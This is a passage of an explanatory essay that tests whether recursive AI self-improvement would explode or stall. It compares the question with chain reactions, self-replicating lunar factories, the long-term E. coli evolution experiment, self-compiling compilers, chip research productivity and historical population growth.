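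That caution was reasonable, since a calculation can cover only the reactions people think to include. In 1954, the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test released three times the expected energy. If Anyone Builds It explains that the designers had counted on fusion from lithium-6 but wrongly treated lithium-7, another form of lithium, as inert.

Still, the 1946 calculation is a much stronger kind of argument than a list of processes that stopped. It was based on the conditions the reaction would need to spread, with assumptions that favoured spreading wherever the facts were unclear, and the result was still that the reaction would die out. A comparable argument about AI would have to show that each round of improvements leads to less than one further round, even on assumptions that favour an explosion.

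### What sets k

Physics and geometry set k, and the reaction, like a fire, does not improve itself. In Chicago, the materials limited k to 1.054, and the size of the pile and the position of the cadmium determined how close k came to that limit. The much higher k of the Hiroshima bomb required concentrated uranium-235, which came from factories that people had to design and build. Yudkowsky points out that a heap of uranium bricks does not push a cadmium rod back out, but an AI with a goal might look for a way around an obstacle.

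Heat from a reaction can change k. In most reactors it lowers k, which helps keep them stable. At Chernobyl in 1986 it raised k by boiling away cooling water that had been absorbing neutrons, and the power climbed faster than exponentially until the reactor blew apart. But this feedback was a side effect of the reactor's design, and the reaction could not find other ways to raise k.

An AI system that does research could look for them. If each model makes the next round of research more productive, k can rise as the process continues. Neither the pile nor the bomb is an example of this. Diminishing returns can also lower k without anything blowing apart.

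## Factories that build factories

A factory that can make every machine inside it can make a second factory, and the two can make more. People who argue that recursive self-improvement is capped often say that such factories would run short of energy and materials. People have observed how real fires and bombs behave, but NASA's design for a self-copying factory was never built, so estimates of both the growth and its limits come from calculation.

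### Von Neumann's automaton

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could copy itself. Animals and plants reproduce without getting simpler, and over long periods some of their descendants have become more complex. Machines, however, seemed able to build only machines simpler than themselves, because a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it cuts, and a machine that builds another needs a full description of it plus the equipment to follow that description.

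In von Neumann's 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, an imaginary machine floats in a reservoir with an unlimited supply of about a dozen kinds of simple parts. It carries instructions on a chain of parts that works like punched tape, and it has three units:

- Unit A builds whatever machine the instructions describe.
- Unit B copies the instructions.
- Unit C controls the other two. It makes A build the new machine and B copy the instructions, then inserts the copy and releases the new machine.

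If the instructions describe A, B and C, the result is a second machine just like the first, with its own instructions.

Unit B copies the tape without interpreting it, much as a photocopier can copy a page in any language. The instructions on the tape therefore don't need to describe themselves, which would require a description of the description, and so on forever. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, calls this double use of the tape, as instructions to follow and as data to copy, the fundamental aspect of the design. Cells use DNA in the same way, reading it to make proteins and copying it when they divide.

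If the tape also describes another device, the machine builds that device as well as a copy of itself. A random change to the description of that device passes to all later generations, but a change to the description of A, B or C usually leaves the offspring unable to reproduce.

Von Neumann concluded that machines below some level of complexity can only make simpler ones, while machines above it can make others more complex than themselves. In lectures from 1949, published after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), he guessed that this level was in the millions of simple parts. He admitted he had no exact definition of complexity. *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* later defined a formal measure of complexity and proved that a threshold exists on it.

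However, Unit A can build something more complex than itself only if the tape it receives contains instructions at least as complex as the result. Von Neumann showed that a machine can build from a better design than its own, but he didn't show how it would find one. He asked whether machines could evolve into more efficient ones, and thought that efficiency needed a clearer definition before anyone could answer.

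His machine is also supplied with ready-made parts, whereas a real factory has to make its parts from rock. He left the questions of fuel and energy for later.

### The lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group at the University of Santa Clara worked out what it would take to build a factory on the Moon that could build more factories. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) proposes landing a 100-ton "seed" factory. Robots would melt the soil into a floor of basalt slabs and dig more soil for a chemical plant, which would extract useful elements. Workshops would turn these into parts, and other robots would assemble the parts into machines under a roof of solar cells. The factory would be 120 metres across.

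The factory would take a year to set up and would then make 100 tons of its own components each year, enough for one copy. Freitas and Zachary (1981), who describe the same design, call both the mass and the one-year replication time trial values. They chose 100 tons partly because four Apollo missions could have carried roughly that much to the Moon.

If every factory builds one copy a year, there are 2 factories after two years, 512 after ten and 131,072 after eighteen. Those 131,072 factories could make about 13 million tons of machinery a year.

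Freitas and Zachary also consider a faster case in which factories cooperate, so that each new machine starts work as soon as it is finished instead of when the whole copy is complete. This shortens the doubling time from twelve months to about eight, although the factories are no more productive than before. Output reaches about a million tons a year after ten years and about 4 billion after eighteen, which was roughly the output of all the world's industry at the time. After eighteen years, output is about 300 times what it would be in the slower case.

 

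Lack of room could slow the growth well before factories covered the Moon. In a paper for the summer study, Vidya Taneja and Peter Walsh treated the factories as tiles on a flat surface. They argued that a factory surrounded by others has no room to build another copy, so only those at the edge can keep building. After a few generations, the number of factories grows with the square of time. Freitas and Zachary replied that transport routes could keep the inner factories supplied and useful.

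If they are right, the Moon's surface has room for about 3.4 billion factories of this size. At one doubling a year, the factories would cover it in about 32 years.

### Closure

These figures assume that the factory can make all of itself. The NASA group used the word "closure" for how much of its own materials, parts, energy and control a factory can supply. Freitas and Zachary show that closure in parts depends on a number much like the multiplication factor k. Making a part may require a machine that contains new kinds of parts, which may require further machines. If each kind of part adds 0.9 new kinds on average, a design that starts with 1,000 kinds ends with 10,000, but if each adds one or more, the number of kinds grows without limit.

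The group calculated how much soil the factory must process for each kilogram of finished machinery. Lunar soil is about 6.8% aluminium, and the group assumed the chemical plant recovers 93% of each element. Machinery that is 10% aluminium therefore needs 1.6 kg of soil per kilogram. Copper makes up only 14 parts per million of the soil, so machinery that is 1% copper needs about 750 kg.

The amount of soil a factory must dig depends on the rarest element it needs. The group's design uses 18 elements and reaches full closure at 45 kg of soil per kilogram of machinery. A factory using the same mix of 84 elements as American industry in the 1970s would need 2,984 kg. But both exceed 90% closure with 14 kg or less. Freitas and Gilbreath conclude that it may be cheaper to make 90 to 95% of the factory on the Moon and import the rest, which they call "vitamins".

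### What a small import does to growth

Importing "vitamins", the parts a factory doesn't make itself, makes sense for the first few factories, but it limits long-run growth to what rockets can deliver from Earth. Suppose rockets deliver 100 tons of vitamins a year and nobody stores any for later. If each factory weighs 100 tons and 5% of that comes from Earth, each copy needs 5 tons of imports, so the rockets can support 20 new factories a year, however many already exist.

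| Share made on the Moon | Most new factories per year | Factories after 10 years | Factories after 18 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | no limit | 512 | 131,072 |
| 99% | 100 | 328 | 1,128 |
| 95% | 20 | 112 | 272 |
| 90% | 10 | 66 | 146 |

Growth is exponential for the first few years in every row. Once imports run short, the number of factories rises by the same amount each year. Having to import 1% of each factory cuts the final number of factories by more than 99%. This is a flow limit: the rate of imports limits growth, as the air coming through the door limits a fire in a room. To keep doubling every year at 95% closure, the rockets would have to deliver about 330,000 tons in the last year alone.

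*Are self replicating machines feasible* treats nearly complete closure as the most critical issue for self-replication. This can be reconciled with the NASA group's advice if the factory starts with imports and later makes replacements for them itself. Cutting the imported share from 5% to 2.5% doubles the number of new factories that the same rockets can support.

On Earth, industry as a whole can already make every machine it uses, but it can't make people, and the world's population took almost 50 years to double to 8 billion. Labour is therefore a kind of vitamin, an input that industry needs but can't produce. Freitas and Zachary report that the Japanese company FANUC planned to open a plant in 1980 where robots would make other robots. The company expected sales of $70 million in the first year with 100 staff, and $300 million five years later with 200. Under that plan, automation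 would have reduced the labour needed per dollar of sales without eliminating it.

### The industrial explosion

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, examines what would happen if AI and robots removed the need for human labour entirely. Forethought calls the paper a rough research note and says it has limited confidence in the methods.

The growth would begin with AI directing human workers, for example through cameras and microphones they wear. Forethought estimates that better workers could double output, better-run companies could triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs could double it again. Together these would produce a one-time gain of about tenfold.

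Robots would then take over the physical work, including making more robots. One of Forethought's two estimates of the first doubling time starts from American manufacturing, which produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (Forethought gives these figures in billions, apparently by mistake.) If all that output were new equipment, the stock would double in about two years, and better management by AI might reduce this to a year or less. This estimate is optimistic, because a factory that makes medicine or breakfast cereal can't easily switch to making machine tools.

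The other estimate starts from a robot that costs $100,000 and does the work of six people earning $40,000 a year, so it would earn back its cost in five months. Forethought lengthens this to one or two years because the robots would need new factories, which are expensive to build quickly. It then shortens the estimate to allow for cheap AI labour. The calculation uses today's wages, which would probably fall as robots became common.

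The final estimate is about a year in the main text and "a few years" in the appendix. For comparison, the most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years.

In the final stage, very small machines would build things faster than large ones can. Forethought uses living things as a guide to how fast this could be. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks, and fruit flies can in days. But fruit flies feed on sugar that plants have made, so, like von Neumann's machine, they start with some of their parts already made.

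### Falling costs

So far the robots only copy themselves. Forethought adds improvement through the experience curve, in which a product's cost tends to fall by a steady percentage each time total production doubles. Across the economy, costs halve after about three doublings, and Forethought's range for robots is one to five. If robots cost half as much to make, the same factories can make twice as many, so the growth rate doubles.

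If costs halve after every n doublings, the growth rate is proportional to A^(1/n), where A is the number of robots, so the growth exponent p is 1 + 1/n. The table shows how long it would take to go from 100,000 humanoid robots to 100 trillion, which is about 30 doublings. The starting number is slightly more than Forethought thinks anyone has made. In every row, the first doubling takes one year.

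| Doublings needed to halve the cost | p | Total time | Last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost never falls | 1 | 30 years | 1 year |
| 5 | 1.2 | 7.6 years | 1 week |
| 3 | 1.33 | 4.8 years | 11 hours |
| 1 | 2 | 2 years | 0.06 seconds |

No factory could double in 0.06 seconds, so the curve must stop holding before that point. This hardly affects the total time. Even if no doubling could take less than a week, none of the totals would rise by more than six months. The length of the first doubling matters much more. If it took three years instead of one, every total would triple.

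The curves are also uncertain because nobody has reliable data for robots. Forethought warns that if costs fall more slowly for some essential type of equipment, that equipment could hold back everything else.

### Energy payback

A factory that runs on solar power has to use energy to make new panels before it can grow. The energy payback time is how long a panel takes to produce as much energy as went into making it, which is very roughly a year for panels today. If the factory stores each panel's output until there is enough to make another, the number of panels can't double in less than the payback time. If it instead pools the energy and adds panels continuously, its growth rate can reach 1/(payback time). The doubling time is then ln 2 (about 0.69) times the payback time, or about eight months for a payback time of one year.

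Even this assumes that all the energy goes into panels. If half goes into mining, steel and robots, the doubling time is at least 17 months.

This limit depends on the design of the panel. Duckweed, a small floating plant, runs on sunlight and can double in a few days. But panels would have to improve a lot to recover the energy used to make them in one day. A square metre of panel in a sunny place produces about 40 watts on average, or 3.5 megajoules a day, so making it could take no more energy than making about 170 grams of steel. Factories could also avoid this particular limit by using nuclear power.

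### Materials, land and heat

Factories also need steel, rare elements and land, and one objection is that the prices of these would soar if demand doubled every year. Forethought replies that shortages have never capped economic growth, because people have found substitutes, used less or mined more. It adds that the human body is made mostly of common elements such as carbon and oxygen, so capable machines don't have to depend on rare ones.

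The reply is more convincing about how large the robot economy could eventually get than about how fast it could grow. The Earth's crust contains far more iron than these robots would need, but opening a new mine often takes more than ten years. Past economies took decades to double, so they had time to open mines. If demand doubled every year, it would grow about a thousandfold in ten years. Robots might open mines faster, but the speed of mining would still limit growth.

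Forethought expects energy to set the final limit. About 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the Earth. If robots could use 5% of it and each needed 100 watts, as a human body does, there would be enough for 100 trillion robots, the number in the table.

Growing from today's humanoid robots to an industry that uses 5% of sunlight would take 30 doublings, but those robots are a tiny part of industry. The world already uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and 5% of sunlight is 500 times as much, or nine doublings. Forethought estimates that energy use could grow between a thousandfold and ten-thousandfold, or 10 to 13 doublings. If costs and doubling times halve every three doublings and the first doubling takes a year, the ninth still takes about two months. Industry might therefore reach its energy limit before it doubled in days, unless it learned to do much more with each watt. Forethought accepts that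 starting closer to the limit would lower the maximum growth rate.

Land and heat might matter sooner still. To supply 10¹⁶ watts, panels that convert 20% of sunlight into electricity would have to cover a quarter of the Earth's surface, nearly as much as all its land. If the power came from nuclear reactors instead, the waste heat would warm the planet by about 5 °C, before counting effects such as melting ice. Serious harm could come well below the cap, as with a room fire.

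### Copying and redesign

The top row of the table of robot costs shows pure copying with no improvement, so the doubling time never changes. The other rows are faster only because the design or the production method gets better.

An experience curve doesn't show who makes the improvements. In the industries behind Forethought's figures, human engineers studied what went wrong and changed the product. The NASA group expected later lunar factories to improve on the first through remote design and control from Earth. The process would be recursive self-improvement only if the factory's own computers did that work.

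Forethought expects AI to improve faster than industry can grow, partly because a developer can run millions of copies of a new model soon after training it, while making millions of robots takes years. But every running copy needs chips, so a chip shortage would limit the number of copies, much as a shortage of vitamins would limit the lunar factories.

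## Living things: populations that stop growing and evolution that does not

Sceptics of an intelligence explosion draw two arguments from biology. The first is that growing populations reach limits. Bacteria multiply until they run out of food, and an invasive species spreads until it fills its territory. The second, which Newman makes in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, is about evolution. A fitter species tends to have a larger population, so more useful mutations can arise. Evolution can also improve the mechanisms it depends on, such as mutation rates and the way animals choose mates. Newman points out that despite these feedback loops, there has been no "biological singularity".

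Newman's argument offers a closer analogy to recursive self-improvement than fires and bombs do, because evolving populations get better at what they do. Researchers have watched bacteria improve in the laboratory for more than 35 years, with their numbers strictly capped.

### A day of unchecked growth

*Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, can divide every 20 minutes in warm broth with plenty of food and oxygen. At that rate, one cell would double 72 times in a day and become about 4.7 × 10²¹ cells. A cell weighs roughly a trillionth of a gram, so together they would weigh about 4,700 tonnes, and after about 44 hours of doubling they would outweigh the Earth.

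Real cultures stop growing within hours. In rich broth, oxygen may run short before food does, or acid waste may build up until growth stops. In a medium with very little sugar, the sugar runs out first. For example, 10 millilitres of medium with a quarter of a milligram of glucose can feed about 500 million cells. At 20 minutes per doubling, a single cell would multiply to that number in less than ten hours. Ten times as much glucose would extend growth by only about an hour.

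### Twelve flasks

The biologist Richard Lenski has used this amount of glucose since February 1988, when he began the long-term evolution experiment (LTEE) at the University of California, Irvine. He started twelve populations from almost identical *E. coli* cells. Every day, a researcher moves 1% of each population into a flask of fresh medium. In each flask, about 5 million cells double between six and seven times, returning to 500 million before the glucose runs out.

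Glucose is a stock limit within a single day, but it acts as a flow limit over the years because the same small ration arrives each day. With unlimited food and space, 82,000 generations of doubling would have multiplied the bacteria by a number with more than 24,000 digits, but in the flasks the population returns to roughly the same size every day.

Every 500 generations, or 75 days, the researchers freeze a sample of each population. The frozen cells stay alive, so researchers can revive them and compare them with their descendants. Michigan State University's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025) reports that the experiment was in Michigan for most of its history before moving to Texas in 2022. It restarted in Michigan at 82,000 generations on 10 September 2025, according to LTEE's *Return of the coli*. The same number of human generations would take about two million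 years.

### Improvement without growth in numbers

The researchers measure progress by mixing equal amounts of evolved bacteria and their ancestor and letting them compete for the same glucose. A harmless genetic marker gives the two types colonies of different colours, so the researchers can count each type before and after. Relative fitness is the number of times the evolved bacteria double, divided by the number of times the ancestor doubles. If the evolved bacteria double 7.5 times in a day and the ancestor 4.4 times, the evolved bacteria have a relative fitness of 1.7 and end the day with more than eight times as many cells as the ancestor.

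All twelve populations improved quickly at first. The ancestor took about an hour to start growing after each transfer, while its descendants evolved to start almost immediately. Later gains were smaller, which might suggest the bacteria were approaching a cap.

In 2013, Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski tested this by fitting two curves to 50,000 generations of data. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, give both equations, where w is relative fitness and t is the number of generations:

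- The hyperbolic curve, w = 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4,431), has a cap at about 1.70.
- The power law, w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.095, has no cap.

The table shows the fitness each curve gives. The last two rows are extrapolations.

| Generations | Hyperbolic curve | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.22 | 1.26 |
| 10,000 | 1.49 | 1.46 |
| 50,000 | 1.64 | 1.70 |
| 100,000 | 1.67 | 1.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.70 | 2.25 |

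Both curves fitted the data well, but the power law fitted much better. When the researchers fitted both curves to only the early data, such as the first 20,000 generations, the hyperbolic curve consistently underestimated the later gains, while the power law predicted them accurately. The curves would have been hard to tell apart by eye, since they stay within about 0.03 of each other from 5,000 to 30,000 generations.

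The 2015 study tested the curves on new data from nine of the populations, since the usual method no longer worked for the other three. In more than 1,100 competitions, Lenski and his colleagues measured how much fitness rose between 40,000 and 60,000 generations. The hyperbolic curve predicted a gain of 1.3% and the power law 3.9%. The actual gain was 5.1%, and all nine populations improved. Adding 5.1% to either curve's value for 40,000 generations gives a fitness above 1.70, so the bacteria had probably already passed the supposed cap.

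This doesn't rule out a higher cap. Lenski and colleagues say only that adaptation can continue "indefinitely—or at least for a long time".

Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, reanalysed the data behind the 2013 study and found the same long-term trend with the LTEE's measure of fitness, which counts the advantage per generation of the ancestor, as with one that counts it per daily cycle. The choice of measure can affect the trend, since in a simulation fitness per generation kept rising after fitness per cycle had leveled off. In the reanalysed data, the fittest population differed between the two measures.

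The number of bacteria did not rise with their fitness, and in the populations living on glucose it fell somewhat as individual cells became larger. A limit on the number of bacteria therefore does not limit how fit they can become. For AI, the sceptics' example of bacteria running out of food applies only to the number of copies of a model.

### How slow uncapped improvement can be

The same experiment supports a better argument for sceptics, that improvement can slow almost to a standstill without reaching a cap. Under the power law, fitness rose by about 37% over the first 5,000 generations and by less than 1% over the 5,000 after generation 50,000.

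The power law can be rewritten as the growth equation dA/dt = cA^p, where A is fitness and the growth exponent p is 1 − 1/0.095, or about −9.5. Because the exponent is negative, each gain makes the next one slower, and a doubling of fitness cuts the rate of improvement more than 700-fold. If the curve held, the bacteria would reach twice the ancestor's fitness after about 286,000 generations, or 118 years of daily transfers, and four times its fitness after more than 170,000 years.

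Wiser and his colleagues reproduced this slowdown with a model that combined two effects. In diminishing-returns epistasis, the same mutation helps a fit cell less than an unfit one. In clonal interference, useful mutations arise in different cells at about the same time, and the families of those cells compete. Lenski chose a strain that reproduces only asexually, so the bacteria can't combine two such mutations by mating. One family usually displaces the other, whose mutation is lost.

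The slowdown doesn't prove this explanation. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) finds that a slowing fitness curve alone is weak evidence for any one model over others, including some in which mutations don't affect one another directly. For example, the bacteria might have used up most of the best mutations early on.

### Evolving a higher mutation rate

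These flasks allow a partial test of Newman's claim that evolution can improve its own machinery. Six of the twelve populations evolved faults in DNA repair. The 2015 study measured mutation rates in three of those six and found that they had risen about a hundredfold. These three were the fittest of the nine populations at 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000 generations. At any one of those times, the probability of these three ranking highest by chance alone is about 1 in 84.

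But the advantage was small compared with the increase in mutations. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, the three populations gained nearly 6% on average and the other six just under 5%. The three had a hundred times as many mutations but improved only about a quarter more, and with so few populations even that difference could be chance.

One reason is that most mutations that affect fitness are harmful, as *High mutation rates limit evolutionary adaptation in Escherichia coli* explains. A cell with a higher mutation rate produces more useful mutations, but it also passes more harmful ones to its descendants. The extra useful mutations also often compete with each other, which is called clonal interference, so some of them are wasted.

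Higher mutation rates can still lead to even higher ones. *Quantitative analysis of relationship between mutation rate and speed of adaptation* describes an antibiotic experiment that began with a strain whose mutation rate was already raised because it lacked one gene. Mutations in other genes then repeatedly raised the rate further. This is close to recursive self-improvement, since a change in the process that produces mutations made further changes in that process likely.

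But the loop can also lower mutation rates. In *Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment*, Maddamsetti and Grant (2020) found that both gene variants that raise mutation rates and variants that lower them had spread in the LTEE. *Adaptive tuning of mutation rates allows fast response to lethal stress* reports that, in a separate experiment on bacteria adapting to ethanol, mutation rates fell quickly once the ethanol concentration stopped rising. The bacteria then had less to gain from new mutations, so the damage those mutations did mattered more.

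One population, Ara+1, may have become worse at evolving. It acquired unusually many mutations from a piece of DNA that inserts copies of itself elsewhere in the genome. These insertions often break genes instead of adjusting them. At 40,000 generations, Ara+1 was the least fit of the nine populations. If less fit bacteria have more room to improve, it should have gained the most fitness over the next 20,000 generations, but it gained the least. Lenski and his colleagues suspect that the broken genes left it with fewer ways to improve, though they call this conjecture.

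The experiment doesn't test all of Newman's argument. Asexual bacteria can't evolve better mate choice, and the daily ration of glucose prevents greater fitness from leading to a larger population and more mutations. Evolution in the wild might therefore speed itself up more than it does in the flasks.

### The population that raised its own cap

The medium also contains citrate, at about eleven times the concentration of glucose. Citrate helps the bacteria obtain iron. *E. coli* also has the chemistry to feed on it, but normally can't when oxygen is present, because the gene for bringing citrate into the cell is switched off. For 15 years, the bacteria left most of the potential food in every flask uneaten.

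In 2003, one flask turned much cloudier than the others. Some of its bacteria had evolved the ability to feed on citrate, and the population grew to several times its previous size. Frozen samples showed that citrate eaters had been present by generation 31,500, about eight months before the flask turned cloudy. They used citrate inefficiently at first, but later mutations improved the ability.

When researchers restarted this population from frozen samples, citrate use evolved again more readily from later samples than from early ones. Earlier mutations had apparently made the innovation possible, so the population's capacity to evolve had changed. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) argue in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* that cells also had to keep this potential until competition subsided. A cell that could barely use citrate would probably have lost out while its rivals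 were still making large gains on glucose, so the slowing of those gains may have helped citrate use to become established.

Some bacteria in the flask that couldn't eat citrate survived on glucose and on substances that the citrate eaters released. Turner, Blount and Lenski report in *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype* (2015) that the two types lived together for more than 10,000 generations before the type that couldn't eat citrate died out.

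A cap calculated in 1988 from the supply of glucose would have been right for 15 years and then several times too low, because it left out citrate, the other food in the flask, which one population evolved the ability to eat. Estimates of a cap on AI also depend on assumptions about what counts as a resource, such as which data a model can learn from or which chips it can run on. But citrate only raised the cap, because it also arrives in a fixed daily amount, and the larger population still stops growing every day. The other eleven populations had the same citrate available for 30 years and did not evolve the ability to eat it.

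### Evolution without planning

Natural selection favours whatever helps a cell or its descendants under the conditions they meet. It can't preserve a harmful mutation on the chance that it will be useful in a thousand generations. A gene that raises the mutation rate often spreads by hitchhiking, meaning it happens to be in the same cell as a useful mutation and gets copied along with it. Selection has no way to favour a higher mutation rate for the sake of faster evolution later.

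People who design AI systems can plan ahead. They can spend a year on a better research method with no immediate gain, or test a change on a small model and discard it if it makes the model worse. They can also combine improvements that different teams found separately, which asexual bacteria can't do. An AI system that took over this work could in principle do the same. The fact that evolution has not produced runaway improvement is therefore only weak evidence that a process that can choose what to improve won't either.

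Planning would not remove every cause of the slowdown, however. It would help most by reducing waste, such as harmful mutations and useful ones lost to competition. A chemist reading the recipe for the medium would have noticed the unused citrate immediately. But if large improvements in the use of glucose are rare, a planner would run short of them too, probably sooner than the bacteria did.

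## Tools that make better tools: iron, compilers, chips and research

Toolmakers, unlike natural selection, can plan, and they often use one generation of tools to make a better one. Smiths shaped iron with iron hammers, and engineers design computer chips on computers. These tools improve with each cycle, as recursive self-improvement requires, but progress has mostly been steady rather than explosive. This history is probably the best evidence sceptics have, though how strongly it supports them depends on why progress stayed slow.

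### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy and works at OpenAI, distinguished weak from strong recursion in November 2026. In weak recursion, a technology is an important input to making more and better versions of itself. Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron and stronger alloys, railways carried the equipment for laying more track, and programmers write software with software. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor on its own. Ball knows of no example. Even people don't qualify, because each generation adds to what the next one knows but doesn't design better brains for its children.

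Ball considers weak recursion the normal way for technologies to develop, and he thinks it is limited by how much capital builders can raise. But he also thinks it could make AI improve faster over the next year or so than ever before, and make the best systems more dangerous. He opposes both handing AI companies over to AI and banning the use of AI to build better AI. He was responding to a study of AI research at Anthropic, in which he saw weak recursion and almost no sign of strong recursion.

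Capital limits how fast a technology can expand more than how large it can get, and the limit loosens as the technology becomes more profitable. Suppose a railway company earns 10% a year on its track and spends half of that on more track. The network grows by 5% a year and doubles about every 14 years. If better locomotives raise the return to 20%, it doubles in a little over seven years.

Ball's definitions also leave a wide gap between them. A technology that did 95% of the work on its successor, with people doing the rest, would still fall short of strong recursion. Within that gap, the important measure is how much sooner the next improvement comes because of the last one, and in some loops it comes no sooner.

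### A compiler that compiles itself

A compiler is a program that translates the code people write into instructions a computer can run. An optimising compiler also rearranges those instructions so that the program runs faster. It can translate its own source code too, which makes the compiler itself faster.

The science fiction author Ted Chiang used this example in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, a 2021 *New Yorker* essay. Olsen explains in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* that Chiang was examining the fear of an intelligence explosion.

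Suppose a programmer has written the source code for an optimising compiler, but the only compiler she can run is an old one that doesn't optimise.

1. The old compiler translates the new source code. The result, version 1, contains all the new optimisations but runs slowly, because the old compiler applied none of them to it. It needs 60 seconds to translate a large program.
2. Version 1 translates the same source code. The result, version 2, contains the same optimisations and also runs faster, because version 1 applied them. It needs 40 seconds.
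3. Version 2 translates the same source code. Versions 1 and 2 follow the same rules, so they turn the same code into the same instructions. Version 3 is therefore identical to version 2, and it also needs 40 seconds.

Every later version is identical too. The first round made the compiler 50% faster and the second made it no faster, so k is zero. The standard build procedure for GCC, a widely used compiler, relies on this. It builds the compiler three times in a row and reports an error if the second and third versions differ.

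The gains stop because version 2 of the compiler runs faster than version 1 but applies the same list of optimisations, and nothing in the process adds to the list. If the programmer writes a new optimisation into the source code, the compiler improves once more and then stops again. It would stop at the same point on an infinitely fast computer, because it hasn't run out of any resource.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, compares the compiler to someone who buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year and spends the interest, so that money makes money only once. If the same person put $100,000 into bonds at 5% and reinvested four-fifths of the interest, the investment would grow by 4% every year. Yudkowsky's test for a sustained loop is whether a windfall would permanently speed up the growth of the person's wealth. A compiler fails the test because making it faster does not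 improve the quality of its next version.

Chiang's example shows that a program can improve itself and still gain very little. It is weaker evidence about a program that could think of new optimisations, because in his example the programmer does that.

### Chips designed on chips

Engineers use software to lay out a chip's circuits and simulate them before production. Better chips run this software faster, so each generation helps somewhat in designing the next, and the loop does not end after one round as the compiler's does.

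Yudkowsky applied his test to Intel, then the leading chip maker. At the time, the speed of computers was doubling about every 18 months. He asked what would happen if Intel's engineers had to work on computers from 1998, ten years out of date, or received sealed computers from 2018. He guessed that the doubling time would be about 19 months with the old computers and 17 with the future ones. Computers cost Intel little compared with salaries and factories, so he doubted that a shortage of computing power was holding its engineers back.

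His guess implies a growth exponent p of about 1.01, so growth would be almost indistinguishable from an ordinary exponential. At one doubling every 18 months, computers become about 100 times as fast in ten years. If that speedup shortens the doubling time from 18 months to 17, research goes about 6% faster, or less than 1% faster for each doubling of computer speed.

One commenter objected that modern chips are too complex to design on old hardware, because engineers have to simulate them first. Yudkowsky replied that Intel could link many old computers together for only a small part of its income. He conceded that simulating the physics of a new kind of chip might be harder, and neither of them had figures from Intel.

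The two positions are compatible. Chip design at Intel would stop at once if the company lost all its computers, but computers twice as fast might not speed it up much. Engineers may need a tool for every design and still spend most of their time on other problems, such as getting smaller circuits to work reliably.

### More research for every doubling

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Such regular progress might suggest that each doubling was as easy as the one before. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested this by splitting growth into two factors:

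growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

They took the growth rate to be a constant 35% a year, continuously compounded, which means the number of transistors rises by 41% from one year to the next. To count the researchers, they added up what 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers spent on research, leaving out spending that probably had little to do with chips. They divided the total by the average income of American men with a university degree. The result is the number of researchers the money could have hired, though companies spent some of it on equipment.

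This number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Since growth stayed the same, research productivity must have fallen 18-fold, which is about 6.8% a year or a halving every ten years.

The estimated fall in research productivity depends on what counts as chip research, ranging from 8-fold on the narrowest count of the whole industry to 26-fold on the broadest. It also depends on how often teams make the same discovery. If this duplication means that the output of ideas rises only with the ¾ power of the number of researchers, 18 times as many researchers would produce about 9 times as many ideas, and productivity would have fallen only about 9-fold.

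Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity has fallen elsewhere too, by about 5% a year for crop yields and 41-fold since the 1930s for the whole American economy. They suggest it may have fallen so fast for chips partly because the industry expanded its research so quickly and worked through the available ideas sooner.

The 18-fold increase in research was spread over 21 or 22 doublings, so each doubling took only about 14% more research than the one before. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to calling this "harder" at all. By its count, chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so the latest doubling added far more transistors than the first. The average researcher in 2014 added about 165,000 times as many transistors to a chip each year as the average researcher in 1971.

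Both measures are valid, but the 14% is more useful here because it measures how strong the feedback would have to be. If every doubling of chip performance had made researchers 14% more productive, a fixed number of them could have kept Moore's law going. By Yudkowsky's guess about Intel, the benefit was less than 1%. The chip industry kept up its pace mainly by spending more on research, as Ball's point about capital would suggest, and better tools contributed much less.

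### Ten thousand years of faster growth

Over a much longer period, one loop of people, tools and ideas did accelerate. Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) starts from the fact that an invention costs the same to make however many people use it. If everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large makes twice as many inventions. Kremer also assumes, following the economist Thomas Malthus, that population grows until the available technology can feed no more people.

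Together, these assumptions make the growth rate of technology proportional to population, and the growth rate of population proportional to that of technology. So population P should follow

dP/dt = cP²

which is the growth equation with p equal to 2, so each doubling takes half as long as the last.

The table gives some of the estimates Kremer used. The last column shows how long the population would take to double if its growth rate stayed the same.

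| Year | Population (millions) | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 15,000 |
| 1 AD | 170 | 0.056% | 1,200 |
| 1700 | 610 | 0.33% | 210 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 83 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 34 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 38 |

Across all his data, annual population growth was about half a percentage point higher for each extra billion people. The early figures are rough because they come from archaeology, and the pattern broke down for a time when the Black Death and the Mongol conquests killed a large share of the population. But errors in the early figures could hardly hide the trend, because prehistoric growth was so close to zero.

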